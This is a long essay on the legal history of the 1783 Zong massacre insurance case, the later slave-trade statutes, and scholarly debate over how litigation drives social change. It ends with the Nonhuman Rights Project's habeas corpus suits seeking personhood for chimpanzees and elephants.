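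The barristers also argued that the policy did not cover the loss. They attributed it not to the sea, as the owners had, but to the captain's mistaking one island for another, casks that held less than he thought, and his failure to stop at Tobago. They said that captives had often died from lack of provisions and that no owner had ever tried to claim for such deaths from his insurers. They accused the crew of drowning people because the crew expected a bad market.

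Pigot went further and asked whether the crew should have killed the captives even if the danger was real. He said that "the life of one man is like the life of another man", and that as long as there was water to divide, the captives had as much right to a share as the captain. He also thought it strange that the people responsible were free to leave the country when they ought to be on trial for murder. Heywood said that he and his colleagues seemed to be appearing for "millions of mankind".

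The insurers had covered a slave ship for profit and would presumably have paid for captives lost in a shipwreck, so their barristers' appeal to humanity was convenient. It was also a legal argument, and it threatened the slave trade more than the argument about casks did. If Pigot was right, no shortage of water could have justified drowning some captives to save the rest, and the owners could not have recovered anything even if they proved the danger.

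John Lee, the Solicitor General, appeared for the owners with a barrister named Chambre. Lee began from the premise that the law allowed "a portion of our fellow-creatures" to become property, and said the question was not whether this was wise. According to Sharp's minutes, he said the captives were goods for the purposes of the insurance: "whether right or wrong, we have nothing to do with it". A blunter speech often attributed to Lee, for instance in Understanding Slavery's *The Zong*, does not match the extracts from the minutes that Hoare prints.

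On the facts, Lee said that contrary winds and calms had stretched a six-week voyage to eighteen weeks. Unusually strong currents had contributed to the mistake about Jamaica, and the ship would have needed at least three weeks to get back there. Seven of the seventeen crew had died after they arrived, which he offered as proof of how badly they had suffered. He denied that there was any evidence of killings after the rain. He also argued that a crew bent on fraud would not have let forty or fifty captives die on board, because nobody could claim insurance for those deaths. This is his best point, although some of those captives may have died too late for the crew to have used the water shortage as a pretext for killing them.

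Lee also claimed that the killings had prevented a revolt in which the captives would, within hours, have killed all the whites. Davenport objected that there had been no insurrection. Lee agreed, but said there would have been one if the crew had not acted. Burnard calls this the crux of the owners' case and infers that the jury had believed it. That seems doubtful, because the owners had pleaded a shortage of water, the printed report does not mention a revolt, and Mansfield described the jury's question simply as one of necessity.

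Another difficulty for Lee was that the facts at the trial did not match the owners' declaration, their formal statement of claim, which alleged that perils of the sea had made the ship "foul and leaky" and delayed it. Lee replied that the owners did not have to prove every detail. Even in a prosecution for murder, he said, the Crown need not prove each circumstance exactly as alleged.

### Mansfield and the horses

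Mansfield explained that he had left the jury to decide only whether the crew had acted from necessity. In his best-known remark, he said that, "though it shocks one very much", the jurors had taken it for granted that drowning slaves was "the same as if horses had been thrown overboard".

In the minutes, Mansfield makes this remark to describe what the jury assumed, though writers often quote it as his own view of slaves. He then said he had learned since the trial that underwriters paid for slaves killed in an attack, as they would for horses, but not for slaves or horses that died naturally. This was an accurate account of the trade. In the private papers of merchants, captains and ship's surgeons, Pearson and Richardson found no hint that anyone in the business regarded captives as anything but cargo, and a group of captives was usually called a "parcel".

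But Mansfield had presided at the trial and did not suggest the jurors had been wrong. He called the comparison of the captives to horses shocking, which did not change its legal effect. If the captives were like horses, the only remaining question was whether there had been enough water. The remark was also dictum, because the judges could order a new trial without deciding whether it was correct.

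### The grounds for a new trial

The court granted the new trial, and the insurers had to pay costs. Mansfield gave two reasons. First, the evidence did not support the loss as the owners had described it. Nobody had proved that the ship was foul and leaky, and its condition "certainly was not the cause of the delay". Second, the crew had thrown captives overboard after the rain, "if the fact be so", when there appeared to be no necessity for it. He said he was ordering a new trial only so that the case could be reconsidered.

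Willes agreed without adding anything. Buller relied entirely on the first reason, which he considered more than a technicality because a court's formal record contained the declaration and the verdict, but not the evidence. If the owners won on this declaration, the record would show a loss by perils of the sea, which the policy plainly covered. The insurers could then never argue that the true cause was the captain's blunder and that the policy did not cover blunders. Buller also rejected Lee's comparison with murder, saying that a prosecutor who named the wrong weapon had still proved a killing, whereas the owners had proved a different cause of loss from the one they had alleged.

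Burnard gives the rain much more weight. According to the minutes, Mansfield said he had not known about it at the trial and called it "a very material circumstance". It was the worst fact for the owners because it removed their excuse for the last killings. But its timing was disputed. Stubbs hinted that rain might have fallen as early as 1 December, while Kelsall put it between 6 and 9 December. The mismatch between the claim and the evidence was the firmer legal ground, because all three judges accepted it and it did not depend on when the rain fell.

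### What the court left undecided

The judges did not decide whether the policy covered the loss. Pearson and Richardson say the court held that the master's negligence was at fault, but in the printed report Buller only assumes, for the sake of argument, that underwriters would have to pay for negligence. He points out that the insurers could not raise the question on this declaration.

The judges also did not decide whether a crew short of water could lawfully drown slaves to save other people. The jury had found necessity, but the judges set that finding aside when they ordered a new trial, and a jury's verdict would not have bound later courts anyway. So the case did not make such killings legal. But Mansfield's second reason implies that drowning the captives before the rain might have been acceptable. He and his colleagues never answered Pigot's argument that drowning them was wrong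 however little water there was.

The court did not have to decide whether the killings were murder, and Sharp's efforts to have the crew prosecuted failed. Nor did it rule on whether English law allowed property in human beings. Lee assumed that it did, and the judges did not challenge him. In Somerset's case, the writ of habeas corpus had forced a ship's captain to justify detaining a particular man. In the Zong insurance claim, the owners had to justify the killings only to the underwriters, who could have ended the case at any time by paying.

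There is no record of a second trial. The insurers had also begun a suit in the Court of Exchequer to obtain sworn evidence. Kelsall gave his answers there in November 1783 and William Gregson in January 1784, so the dispute was still going on eight months after the hearing. Dyble says the parties settled out of court, while Burnard says only that the new trial does not seem to have taken place and that the owners did not get their money.

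Burnard speculates that the insurers would have paid without contesting the claim if the crew had stopped after the second group. The claim would have been for 96 people, or £2,880, and the law on killing captives to prevent a revolt was fairly favourable to owners. If he is right, the public learned of the first 96 deaths only because the crew went on to kill more people, and those killings were even harder to defend as necessary.

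### Explaining Mansfield's conduct

Mansfield had freed Somerset, and he was bringing up his great-niece Dido Belle, the daughter of a slave, in his own house. Krikler (2007), in *The Zong and the Lord Chief Justice*, therefore doubts that prejudice explains how Mansfield behaved in the Zong case. He points instead to Mansfield's life's work of turning a confused mass of commercial rules into an orderly system that merchants could rely on. On this account, Mansfield wanted to keep the basic principles of insurance law intact and could do so only by treating the captives as cargo. Krikler thinks this drove him to deny their humanity and to shut out the possibility of murder charges.

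Krikler also argues that Mansfield's statements in court were incompatible with the law of murder. Matthew Hale, a chief justice of the previous century, had written that a man may not kill an innocent person to save his own life. English judges applied that principle in 1884 to two shipwrecked sailors who had killed and eaten a cabin boy. If the principle protected the captives on the Zong, the killings were crimes even if the crew really was about to die of thirst. In that case, Mansfield should at least have asked whether anyone could insure against the results of a crime.

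Part of this criticism is unfair to Mansfield. He was hearing a motion in a civil case between two groups of businessmen, so he could not have tried anyone for murder. Sharp himself thought that prosecuting a murder at sea was a matter for the Admiralty. But Mansfield could have said that necessity was no defence to drowning people, and Pigot had given him the opportunity. Krikler's theory explains Mansfield's silence fairly well, because a ruling that slaves were not ordinary cargo would have unsettled many insurance policies.

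Arvind (2012), in *'Though it Shocks One Very Much'*, asks whether the law really left Mansfield no choice. He compares the Zong case with Bancoult, in which the House of Lords upheld the British government's expulsion of the people of the Chagos Islands. In both, the judges expressed distress but used formalist language, speaking as if the rules dictated the result. Arvind examined the law as it stood before each decision and concluded that it did not support the judges' reasoning. He thinks both decisions were pragmatic, and that the judges were worried about the practical effects of ruling the other way and the precedent it would set.

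The two explanations are compatible, since protecting commercial law is a practical aim. Arvind's is easy to believe because Mansfield had worried openly in 1772 about the cost of freeing 14,000 people. But Mansfield gave no such reason in 1783, so both historians have to infer his motives from the weakness of his legal argument. Part of that argument had support, since merchants had long insured slaves as goods and English courts had repeatedly enforced contracts that treated them as property. The weak step was to conclude that because a person could be property, a crew could destroy that person like any other property.

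### Older law on throwing slaves overboard

Dyble looked at what European lawyers wrote before the late eighteenth century about throwing slaves overboard, and found that most of them either rejected the idea or never considered it.

The question was ancient. Cicero reports a philosopher asking whether a crew in danger should throw an expensive horse or a cheap slave overboard, but gives no answer himself. Roman law barred any valuation of slaves who perished in the sea. Scholars disagree about whether this rule covered slaves the crew had deliberately thrown overboard. Dyble thinks it did, in which case Roman law did not forbid the act but gave the owner no compensation. A claim like the Gregsons' would then have failed as general average even if the necessity was real.

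Later writers were more definite. In 1617 the Flemish commentator Mattheus De Vicq wrote that sailors should not save even a very precious horse over a common slave, "who is, however, a man". This is nearly the opposite of the assumption Mansfield attributed to his jury. Arnold Vinnius wrote in 1647 that crews threw merchandise into the sea to save men, and he counted slaves among the men. De Vicq and the jurist Reinhold Curicke accepted that people might have to die so that others could live, but they wanted everyone at risk to draw lots, whereas the crew of the Zong drew none and chose only captives.

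The case of the Madonna di Monte Nero shows a similar attitude in practice. The ship was also carrying 54 slaves, whom the crew had not thrown overboard, and the court had counted their value when it worked out what each owner should contribute. Giovanni Francesco Cardi, who was due to receive them, objected that slaves were passengers and not merchandise. Other merchants confirmed that slaves never entered into general average at Livorno, and the highest civil court in Tuscany ordered a review of the case. Cardi was trying to avoid a bill of 1,237 pieces of eight, not to help the slaves. Dyble thinks the custom rested on fairness between owners. If nobody would compensate Cardi for slaves lost in a jettison, he should not have to pay when others lost their goods.

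Dyble concludes that the law of the Atlantic trade was new. Lawyers in seventeenth-century Tuscany could regard a slave as property and still refuse to call him merchandise, but that distinction had gone by the time of the Zong. Dyble also says that the insurers' lawyers questioned neither the captives' status as merchandise nor whether it was permissible to sacrifice them. He is wrong on the second point, because Pigot questioned whether the sacrifice was permissible, at some length, in the minutes that Hoare prints.

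This history is limited evidence about the Zong. These writers' opinions did not bind King's Bench, although English authors on maritime law did refer to the Roman rules. Most of these writers were imagining a storm, in which throwing a few people overboard would hardly lighten the ship, and Dyble admits that they knew or cared little about the Atlantic trade. The Mediterranean also had no single rule, since Genoa and Messina apparently counted slaves in general average. Insurance contracts suggest that by the later eighteenth century, merchants in the Atlantic trade often expected compensation for slaves whom a crew had sacrificed.

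In 1783, the year of the hearing, the French insurance lawyer Balthazard-Marie Émérigon still defended the older view, maintaining in a treatise that the law had never allowed crews to jettison slaves. He cited Cicero and the German jurist Samuel Pufendorf in support, but neither had taken a side, and De Vicq and Vinnius would have been better authorities for his claim.

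## What a lawsuit can do besides deliver a verdict

The Zong litigation ended without a final judgment, and nobody went to prison for the killings. But a lawsuit can have effects that do not depend on who wins. It can create a public record, because witnesses give evidence on oath and lawyers state their positions in open court. Its publicity may draw some people to the cause, and it can lead a legislature to change the law. It can also provoke a backlash, in which opponents who had paid little attention begin to organise.

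### Equiano's visit

On 19 March 1783, thirteen days after the jury found for the owners of the Zong, Olaudah Equiano called on Granville Sharp. Equiano was a former slave who had bought his freedom and had worked for years as a sailor. In his diary, which Hoare prints, Sharp called him Gustavus Vasa, a version of the name that an owner had given him. Sharp wrote that Equiano had told him the crew of an English slave ship had thrown 130 people alive into the sea.

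Sharp acted at once, consulting a Dr Bever on 20 March about prosecuting "the murderers of the Negroes". The next day he called on two bishops and on General Oglethorpe, the founder of the Georgia colony, who had once advised Equiano to go to Sharp for help. On 22 March he instructed a firm of lawyers to begin a prosecution in the Admiralty Court against everyone involved, but nothing came of it.

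Sharp needed evidence, and the insurers had their own reasons for collecting it. Gloucestershire Archives' *Transcripts of extracts from documents in the Granville Sharp collection* includes a letter he wrote the day after the King's Bench hearing in May. In it he called the dispute "a mere mercenary business" about money, but said he hoped to get enough evidence from it to start a prosecution for murder. This explains why he had taken a shorthand writer to court. He also obtained an official copy of the insurers' bill in the Court of Exchequer, which set out their version of the facts.

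Most of what historians know about the killings comes from the litigation. No formal report of the March trial survives, and the short printed report of the May hearing did not appear until 1831, so historians rely mainly on Sharp's minutes and the sworn answers in the Exchequer suit. Neither would exist if the insurers had simply paid. Sharp thought that without the quarrel over money, the killings might have remained known only to slave dealers.

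### The request for a murder trial

On 2 July Sharp wrote to the Lords Commissioners of the Admiralty, the board that ran the navy. He enclosed the Exchequer bill, the minutes and his own account of the killings, and asked whether there was enough evidence to put before a grand jury. He told them where to find witnesses. Robert Stubbs, the passenger, was in London. Stubbs had told Sharp that he saw several people in the water but did not see who threw them in. The owners could probably say where the crew had gone, and the lawyers on both sides could confirm what everyone had admitted in court.

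Sharp's account also addressed the owners' claim that the captives had been about to revolt. The crew had brought the last group on deck with their hands free, more than ten at once, and had bound and drowned some in front of the others. Sharp argued that men who feared a revolt would not have done this. This is a good argument about the last killings, but it has little bearing on the women and children whom the crew had pushed through the cabin windows days earlier.

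On 18 July Sharp sent a copy to the Duke of Portland, the prime minister. His letter urged Portland to abolish the slave trade and West Indian slavery, and warned him that delaying even a day might endanger his soul. London Museum's *The Zong Massacre Trial* describes the letter as a request for a murder trial, but Sharp told Portland that he was not asking him to punish the crew, which was a matter for the Admiralty. The Admiralty had not answered by then, and according to Jamaica Observer's *The Zong Massacre* (2017), historians have never found a reply.

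Sharp faced several obstacles. Special Admiralty sessions, rather than the ordinary criminal courts, tried killings on the high seas, so the judges who had heard about the drownings in May could not try anyone for them. Collingwood, the captain, was dead, and his crew had scattered. The two best witnesses, Stubbs and the first mate, James Kelsall, might have incriminated themselves by testifying.

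The owners' barrister, John Lee, had also objected to a murder prosecution on principle. At the hearing he turned to look at Sharp and told the judges that someone in court meant to bring one. He said this would be "madness", because the captives were property. Sharp replied in his account that they were property only in a limited sense, since they were still human beings, and that their right to their own lives outranked anyone's claim to their service.

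No court had accepted Lee's argument in a murder case, and it probably would not have prevented a trial. *Court Cases*, a list of British lawsuits about slavery, includes Rex v Kimber (1792), in which John Kimber, the captain of a Bristol slave ship, was tried at the Admiralty sessions for murdering an African girl. The jury acquitted him, and two of the witnesses against him were later tried for perjury. But the case did reach a jury, so a captive's status as property did not rule out a murder charge. The Admiralty could probably have prosecuted the Zong's crew in 1783 and chose not to. Without a reply from the Admiralty, nobody can be sure why.

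### Necessity and murder

The crew would presumably have pleaded necessity. The best authority against that plea was Matthew Hale's rule, on which Krikler relies. Hale wrote that a man threatened with death unless he kills an innocent bystander must die rather than do it, though he may kill the attacker in self-defence.

Sharp drew the same line. He argued that self-defence required an actual attack by the person killed, and the drowned captives had attacked nobody. He also rejected the argument that the crew could kill a few people to save many. If everyone on board had died of thirst, that would have been a misfortune left in God's hands, but killing even one innocent person was murder and endangered the killer's soul. Readers without Sharp's faith may find it hard to accept that everyone dying would have been the lesser evil. Hale's rule does not depend on that comparison, because the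 only test is whether the victim had done anything to lose the law's protection.

English judges first tested the rule on facts like these in 1884, in R v Dudley and Stephens. Three men and a cabin boy, Richard Parker, had been adrift for about twenty days when Tom Dudley and Edwin Stephens killed Parker, who was already very ill. A passing ship rescued the men four days later. The jury found that the men would probably have died if they had not eaten him, and left the law to the judges, who held that the killing was still murder. Lord Coleridge, the chief justice, asked who was to judge such a necessity, and how anyone could measure the value of one life against another. The Crown reduced the death sentences to six months in prison.

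Dudley and Stephens had a much stronger claim of necessity than the Zong's crew, who still had several casks of water when they began killing people. Under the rule in the 1884 judgment against Dudley and Stephens, the crew would have had no defence. In 1783, however, Sharp could rely only on Hale's treatise, which judges respected highly but were not bound to follow.

### What Parliament changed

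Parliament first regulated the slave trade in 1788, with an Act that dealt mostly with overcrowding (full text in pdavis.nl's *Legislation on the slave trade*). A ship could carry five captives for every three tons of its burden up to 201 tons, or about 1.67 per ton, and fewer for each ton above that. The Zong had carried 2.26 per ton by Burnard's figures. The captain had to pay £30 for each captive over the limit, which was also the sum for which the Gregsons had insured each person on the Zong.

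Other clauses gave officers a reason to keep people alive. If no more than two captives in a hundred died, the captain received £100 and the surgeon £50. The surgeon also had to keep a journal of deaths and their causes and swear to it at the first British port. This would have made it harder for evidence to disappear as the Zong's log did. The Act required captains to have experience, but two full voyages as a ship's surgeon were enough, so a man with Collingwood's background could still have qualified.

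The twelfth section allowed owners to insure captives only against perils of the sea, piracy, insurrection, capture by the enemy, fire, and barratry, which means serious misconduct by the captain or crew against the owners. Any other policy was void. The list omitted both jettison, which the standard English policy covered, and the phrase about "all other perils" that usually ended a policy and on which the Zong's owners had relied.

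Under the 1788 Act, another owner could still have claimed for a loss by perils of the sea, arguing as the Gregsons did that bad weather had caused a shortage of water and that the shortage had forced the crew to drown people. Parliament closed this gap by barring owners from recovering anything for captives who died naturally or from ill-treatment, or who were thrown overboard "on any account whatsoever". A footnote to the printed report of *Gregson v Gilbert* attributes this rule to Acts of 1790 and 1794 together. The insurance clause of the 1790 Act, also printed on pdavis.nl, only repeats the list from 1788, so the rule seems to date from 1794.

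Tatham v Hodgson (1796) blocked another route to an insurance payout, because King's Bench refused to treat captives' starvation on a delayed voyage as a loss caused by the sea. If the owners had won, almost any death from hunger or thirst on a slow voyage could have become an insured loss. After 1796 owners could recover nothing for captives who died of thirst or whom the crew drowned to save water. This removed what had been the financial reason for the first killings on the Zong, if Collingwood's reported speech to his officers is genuine.

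According to the footnote, these statutes were "probably" the result of the Zong case. That is convincing for the words about throwing people overboard, since it is hard to see why Parliament would have included them if nobody had made such a claim. It is less convincing for the rest, because Sir William Dolben, who sponsored the 1788 Act, had visited a slave ship and was mainly concerned about crowding. Eleven years also passed between the hearing and the 1794 Act. Even then, Parliament changed only what owners could recover. It did not declare that drowning captives was murder, and merchants could keep insuring people as cargo until the trade became illegal in 1807.

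### Did the case launch the abolition movement?

Some writers give the Zong much more credit than this. Siddharth Kara's 2025 history of the ship, *The Zorg*, is subtitled "A Tale of Greed and Murder That Inspired the Abolition of Slavery". The Kirkus review of the book says that no abolition movement as such existed in 1783, and that publicity about the case converted many Britons. Understanding Slavery sees a "direct line of descent" from the outrage of 1783 to the founding of the Abolition Society in 1787. Burnard says the case turned a minor campaign by marginal figures into the most significant moral campaign in British history.

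The historian Seymour Drescher, who discussed the case in *The Shocking Birth of British Abolitionism* (2012), thinks it had little immediate effect. Newspaper coverage supports this view, since only one London paper reported the March trial and little else about the killings appeared in print before 1787. Sharp had tried to publicize the killings by sending an account to the newspapers and circulating copies of the minutes. Michelle Faubert, in *Granville Sharp's Uncovered Letter and the Zong Massacre* (2018), argues that he also meant to publish his letter to the Admiralty, to show the public that the state had sanctioned mass murder. In 2015 she found the only known fair copy in a volume of pamphlets, mostly about medicine, at the British Library, which had not known it was there.

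Sharp's correspondence also supports Drescher, because the people who responded to him were mostly on his side already. The Bishop of Peterborough called the killings one of the most inhuman barbarities he had ever read of, but Sharp had praised him in a letter dated 1779 for reading every book he could find on the slave trade in order to argue against it. Beilby Porteus, the Bishop of Chester, had preached on behalf of enslaved Africans before he answered Sharp. Porteus had learned of the case from a newspaper and from a friend who was at the trial. He told Sharp he hoped the public would take notice, which suggests it had not yet done so.

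The Quakers are a more promising link. Sharp sent an account of the killings to William Dillwyn, a Quaker, in April 1783, and that summer 273 Quakers petitioned Parliament against the slave trade. The timing suggests a connection, but American Quakers had been urging English Quakers to act for years. Sharp's own campaign does not seem to have produced the Abolition Society. When it began in 1787, he told his brother that its members were "chiefly Quakers" and that he had thought it his duty to join when they invited him.

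The case for a large effect rests mainly on what abolitionists wrote later. Thomas Clarkson, the movement's chief investigator, called the Zong killings "unparalleled in the memory of man" in 1788 and was still retelling the story in 1839. Several other abolitionists used it, often without naming the ship or its captain, so that readers could imagine it happening on any slave ship. This shows that campaigners found the story useful, but not how many people it persuaded or whether there would have been fewer petitions in 1788 without it.

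Part of the disagreement is about dates. Drescher is right about the first few years, and Burnard's claim is more plausible for the late 1780s, when a committee existed to print and distribute the story. The Zong probably did not launch the movement, but it gave the movement an atrocity with dates, numbers and sworn evidence. The slave traders could not easily deny it because they had described it themselves to claim the insurance money.

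### The argument over courts and social change

American scholars have argued about the effects of litigation with much better evidence, especially about Brown v Board of Education, the 1954 case in which the Supreme Court held that racially segregated public schools were unconstitutional. Gerald Rosenberg (1991), in *The Hollow Hope*, argues that courts can almost never produce significant social reform on their own, because judges have to work within existing law, need the support of politicians, and have no means of enforcing their orders.

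Rosenberg relies heavily on school enrolment. Ten years after Brown, only about 1% of Black children in the South attended school with white children. Congress then passed the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and began giving schools large sums of federal money, which they could lose if they stayed segregated. By 1972–73 the figure was about 91%. Rosenberg also looked for indirect effects by measuring press coverage of civil rights, and found no lasting increase after Brown that he could attribute to the ruling. The enrolment figures are hard to dispute. The press counts are weaker evidence, because a ruling may matter a lot to a few organisers without changing what magazines print. The same objection applies to counting newspaper reports about the Zong.

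Michael Klarman, in *From Jim Crow to Civil Rights* (2004), agrees that *Brown* did little directly for integration but thinks it had a powerful effect on its opponents, turning white voters in the South against moderates. George Wallace lost the 1958 race for governor of Alabama to a harder segregationist, took up defiance himself, and won in 1962. Such politicians had strong reasons to meet demonstrators with force. When television showed the police in Birmingham, Alabama, using dogs and fire hoses in 1963, northern opinion shifted toward civil rights and Congress acted. On this view, the ruling helped bring about reform by provoking a violent reaction that its supporters had not wanted.

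Klarman relies on the record of southern elections before and after 1954 and on the timing of the violence and the legislation. The change in southern politics is well documented, but the later steps of the argument are more open to doubt, since the civil rights movement had other causes and its leaders chose Birmingham partly because they expected the police there to overreact.

There is little sign of a backlash against the Zong hearing, probably because ordering a new trial in an insurance case didn't threaten other people's businesses. West Indian planters had attacked the Somerset judgment in print, and they reacted again when Parliament took up the slave trade. In 1790 a correspondent in Grenada told Sharp that planters there wished they had him, Dolben and the abolitionist MP William Wilberforce in their fields with hoes. Each time, planters and traders reacted roughly in proportion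 to what they stood to lose.

Other scholars think Rosenberg looks for change in the wrong place. In *Rights at Work* (1994), Michael McCann studied the American campaign for equal pay between jobs of comparable value, such as those of secretaries and truck drivers. By the mid-1980s federal courts had largely rejected the legal theory behind it. McCann interviewed activists and followed local campaigns, and found that the lawsuits had still helped unions recruit, led workers to see low pay as discrimination, and put pressure on employers. In Washington State a public employees' union won at trial in 1983 and lost on appeal in 1985, but the state still agreed to a settlement that raised wages. McCann's evidence comes largely from people who had given years to the campaign and might overrate the value of its lawsuits, though the Washington settlement is evidence that does not depend on their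 memories.

Sharp's reputation sometimes gave him this kind of leverage. Hoare describes a Tahitian whom a ship's crew had kidnapped and put to work hunting seals. The merchants who owned the ship said they would rather spend £500 resisting his claim than pay him a farthing. When they learned that Sharp was backing him, they proposed arbitration, and their own arbitrator awarded him about £30, an ordinary seaman's wages for the voyage. He received the money, but the award set no precedent.

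In *Winning Through Losing* (2011), Douglas NeJaime goes further and argues that a defeat can be useful. Advocates can use it to raise money, rouse their supporters, and tell legislators that only they can now fix the problem. Sharp did something similar in July 1783, when he used the owners' verdict to argue that the government had to end the slave trade. NeJaime's evidence is case studies of American campaigns, including the one for gay rights. They show how skilled advocates can benefit from a loss, but not how often they do, since campaigns that collapsed after losing in court get less study. A loss also leaves a precedent that the other side can cite, which is a serious problem for the lawyers who have repeatedly lost habeas corpus suits for chimpanzees and elephants.

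McCann and NeJaime both studied movements that already had members, money and staff when they went to court. Rosenberg could accept most of their findings, because he denies only that courts can do much without such support. Sharp had very little support in 1783. He had the minutes, some sympathetic bishops and a few Quaker contacts, but a national committee that could use them did not form for another four years.

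## Legal personhood in the habeas corpus suits for chimpanzees and elephants

Since December 2013 the Nonhuman Rights Project, an American nonprofit founded by the lawyer Steven Wise, has gone to court in at least seven states to free chimpanzees and elephants by habeas corpus. It relies on Somerset's case, among others, and it has lost every suit that has reached a final ruling. Most of the judges ruled against it mainly because the writ protects persons and, in their view, an animal is not a person.

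### Persons, humans and moral patients

A legal person is an entity that the law treats as able to hold rights, duties or both. A company is a legal person, since it can own land, sue and pay fines. New Zealand's parliament made the Whanganui River one in 2017. A moral patient is a being whose interests matter morally for its own sake, regardless of its legal status. "Human being" is a biological category that matches neither of the other two. A newborn baby belongs to all three categories, while a company is only a legal person.

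Most people would call a dog a moral patient, and the law partly reflects this view by making cruelty to a dog a crime. But a cruelty statute does not make the dog a legal person. A prosecutor decides whether to bring a charge, and if the prosecutor does nothing, the dog has no claim of its own.

Legal personhood can also cover some rights and not others. A company can own property but cannot vote or marry, and under maritime law a claimant can sue a ship. A court could therefore treat an elephant as a person only for habeas corpus, which is all the Nonhuman Rights Project says it wants.

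Personhood is easy to confuse with standing, the right to bring a particular claim before a court. On the usual view, only a legal person can have standing, though a legal person may still lack it in a dispute that doesn't affect them. Several courts have ruled against animals on the grounds that they are not legal persons and therefore lack standing.

### The next friend

A next friend sues on behalf of a party who cannot sue alone, much as Somerset's godparents did for him. The claim still belongs to that party, so it fails if the party has no right that the court can enforce.

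American courts disagree about whether a stranger may act for an animal. Federal courts generally expect a next friend to show dedication to the claimant's interests, and often a significant relationship as well. In 2018 a federal appeals court criticised the charity PETA for falling short of this standard in its suit over the copyright in photographs that a macaque called Naruto took of himself. The judges also said that nobody could be an animal's next friend unless Congress allowed it. In 2017 a Connecticut judge dismissed the Nonhuman Rights Project's first elephant suit in that state, partly because the Project had no relationship with the elephants.

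Michigan's law is broader and lets any person apply for the writ on behalf of anyone restrained. In *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc v DeYoung Family Zoo, LLC*, Ackerman (2025), writing for the state's Court of Appeals, accepted that the Project plainly qualified. The court therefore counted a corporation as a "person" who could apply for the writ, but held that chimpanzees were not persons who could benefit from it.

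An animal can never disown its next friend, as a human claimant usually can once he is free to speak. This matters because the Project wants a precedent as well as a better home for its clients. Eugene Fahey, a retired judge of New York's highest court, supports the Project in *Brief of Amicus Curiae the Honorable Eugene M. Fahey* (2026). He writes that its early petitions expressly did not seek improved welfare for the chimpanzees, only recognition of their right to liberty. Someone concerned solely with one caged chimpanzee might also have asked for a bigger cage, in case the claim to liberty failed.

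### How the Project litigates

The Project chooses which states to file its suits in. Before the first suits, its lawyers compared case law across the country and picked New York, partly because its judges had often revised the common law and partly because a petitioner there could appeal the refusal of a writ without asking permission.

The Nonhuman Rights Project relies on the common law because judges made that law and can change it. In the New York chimpanzee cases, as Fahey recounts, it argued that the detention itself was unlawful, whatever the conditions. It does not claim that the owners broke any animal-cruelty statute. The detention claim is hard to win, but it suits a test case. If the legal wrong were a small cage, the owner could build a larger one and the case would end with no ruling about liberty.

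The evidence consists of affidavits (sworn written statements) from scientists who study the species. They say the animals are autonomous, meaning roughly that they make choices and direct their own lives. In Michigan the experts included the primatologist Jane Goodall. In her dissent in the Michigan Supreme Court's *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v DeYoung Family Zoo, LLC* (2026), Justice Elizabeth Welch accepted that chimpanzees are self-aware, plan for the future, show empathy and grieve. She also retold the story of Bruno, a laboratory chimpanzee who had learned some American Sign Language and signed "key out" when a researcher asked his name. The story is one man's account of one animal, and Bruno was not among the chimpanzees in the case.

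Welch called the scientists' evidence "seemingly undisputed" and Fahey calls it unrebutted. Both are right, but the owners have had little reason to dispute it, because a judge deciding whether to dismiss a petition at the outset assumes that the facts in it are true, as Hiraoka (2026) did in *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. City and County of Honolulu*. No court has yet tested the evidence at a trial.

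The Project asks courts to transfer the animals to an accredited sanctuary, not to release them outright. When it loses, it often files again, and it has brought the same animals' cases before several courts by relying on the traditional rule that a prisoner refused habeas corpus by one judge could ask another. This does not work everywhere. Ackerman pointed to an old Michigan ruling that a refusal is final unless a higher court reverses it, though a later Michigan decision supports the opposite view.

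### New York, 2013 to 2018

The first clients included two adult chimpanzees. Tommy lived in a small cage on a used-trailer lot in Gloversville, and Kiko in a cage in a cement storefront in Niagara Falls. Trial judges refused both petitions.

In December 2014 an appeal court in Albany unanimously upheld the refusal in Tommy's case. It said the law had never treated animals as persons for habeas corpus, and that chimpanzees could not bear legal duties or answer for their actions, so it would be inappropriate to give them legal rights. A month later an appeal court in Rochester rejected Kiko's petition, holding that even if he was a person, habeas corpus was unavailable because the Project wanted only to move him from one place of confinement to another. New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, declined to hear either case.

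The suit for Hercules and Leo was more successful for a time. Scientists at Stony Brook University, on Long Island, were using the two young chimpanzees to study walking. In April 2015 Justice Barbara Jaffe, a trial judge in Manhattan, ordered the university to come to court and justify holding them. The heading of her order originally included the words "writ of habeas corpus", which led reporters to announce that she had recognised chimpanzees as persons, but she struck out the words the next day.

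Jaffe ruled in July that the Project could sue on the chimpanzees' behalf and that an earlier refusal did not stop it from trying again. But the Albany decision bound her, so she denied the petition. She added that efforts to extend legal rights to chimpanzees were understandable and might succeed some day. That remark was dictum, though Justice Welch quoted it eleven years later. The university stopped using the pair, and in 2018 they went to a sanctuary in Georgia, so the Project got much of what it had asked for despite losing in court. The lawsuit probably helped, but federal agencies were also making research on chimpanzees much harder at the time.

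The Project filed again for Tommy and Kiko in Manhattan. To answer the Albany court, it submitted new affidavits to show that chimpanzees recognise duties to one another and to people they live with. In June 2017 the appeal court in Manhattan unanimously rejected both petitions. It held that the new affidavits did not justify a second attempt, that a chimpanzee's social obligations were not the same as legal accountability, and that moving the chimpanzees to a sanctuary would not release them.

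The Court of Appeals again declined to take the cases in May 2018. Fahey agreed with that result but wrote a separate opinion criticizing the lower courts for denying that a chimpanzee was a person simply because it was not human. He thought courts should ask whether an intelligent animal has a right to liberty, whatever label the law gives it, and he wrote that a chimpanzee is "not merely a thing". He also said he had come to doubt his own 2015 vote against hearing the cases. His opinion did not bind any court, but the Project could now quote a judge on New York's highest court.

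### Happy

Happy, an Asian elephant, had lived at the Bronx Zoo since 1977. In 2005 researchers marked her head in a place she could see only in a mirror, and she repeatedly touched the mark with her trunk. Scientists take this as evidence of self-awareness. In 2020 the trial judge called the Project's arguments extremely persuasive but said precedent required her to dismiss the petition. This time the Court of Appeals agreed to hear the case, becoming the first state high court in the United States to do so for an animal.

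The New York Court of Appeals ruled against Happy, an elephant, by five votes to two in June 2022. In *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. ex rel. Happy v. Breheny*, Chief Judge Janet DiFiore started from the premise that habeas corpus had for centuries protected the liberty of human beings. She wrote that nobody disputed that elephants were intelligent and deserved proper care, but that this did not make Happy a person who was being illegally detained. Russell and Mann (2022), in *New York Court of Appeals Roundup*, summarise the majority as holding that an animal's level of intelligence makes no difference. The majority also feared the effects that a ruling for Happy would have on farming, medical research and pet ownership.

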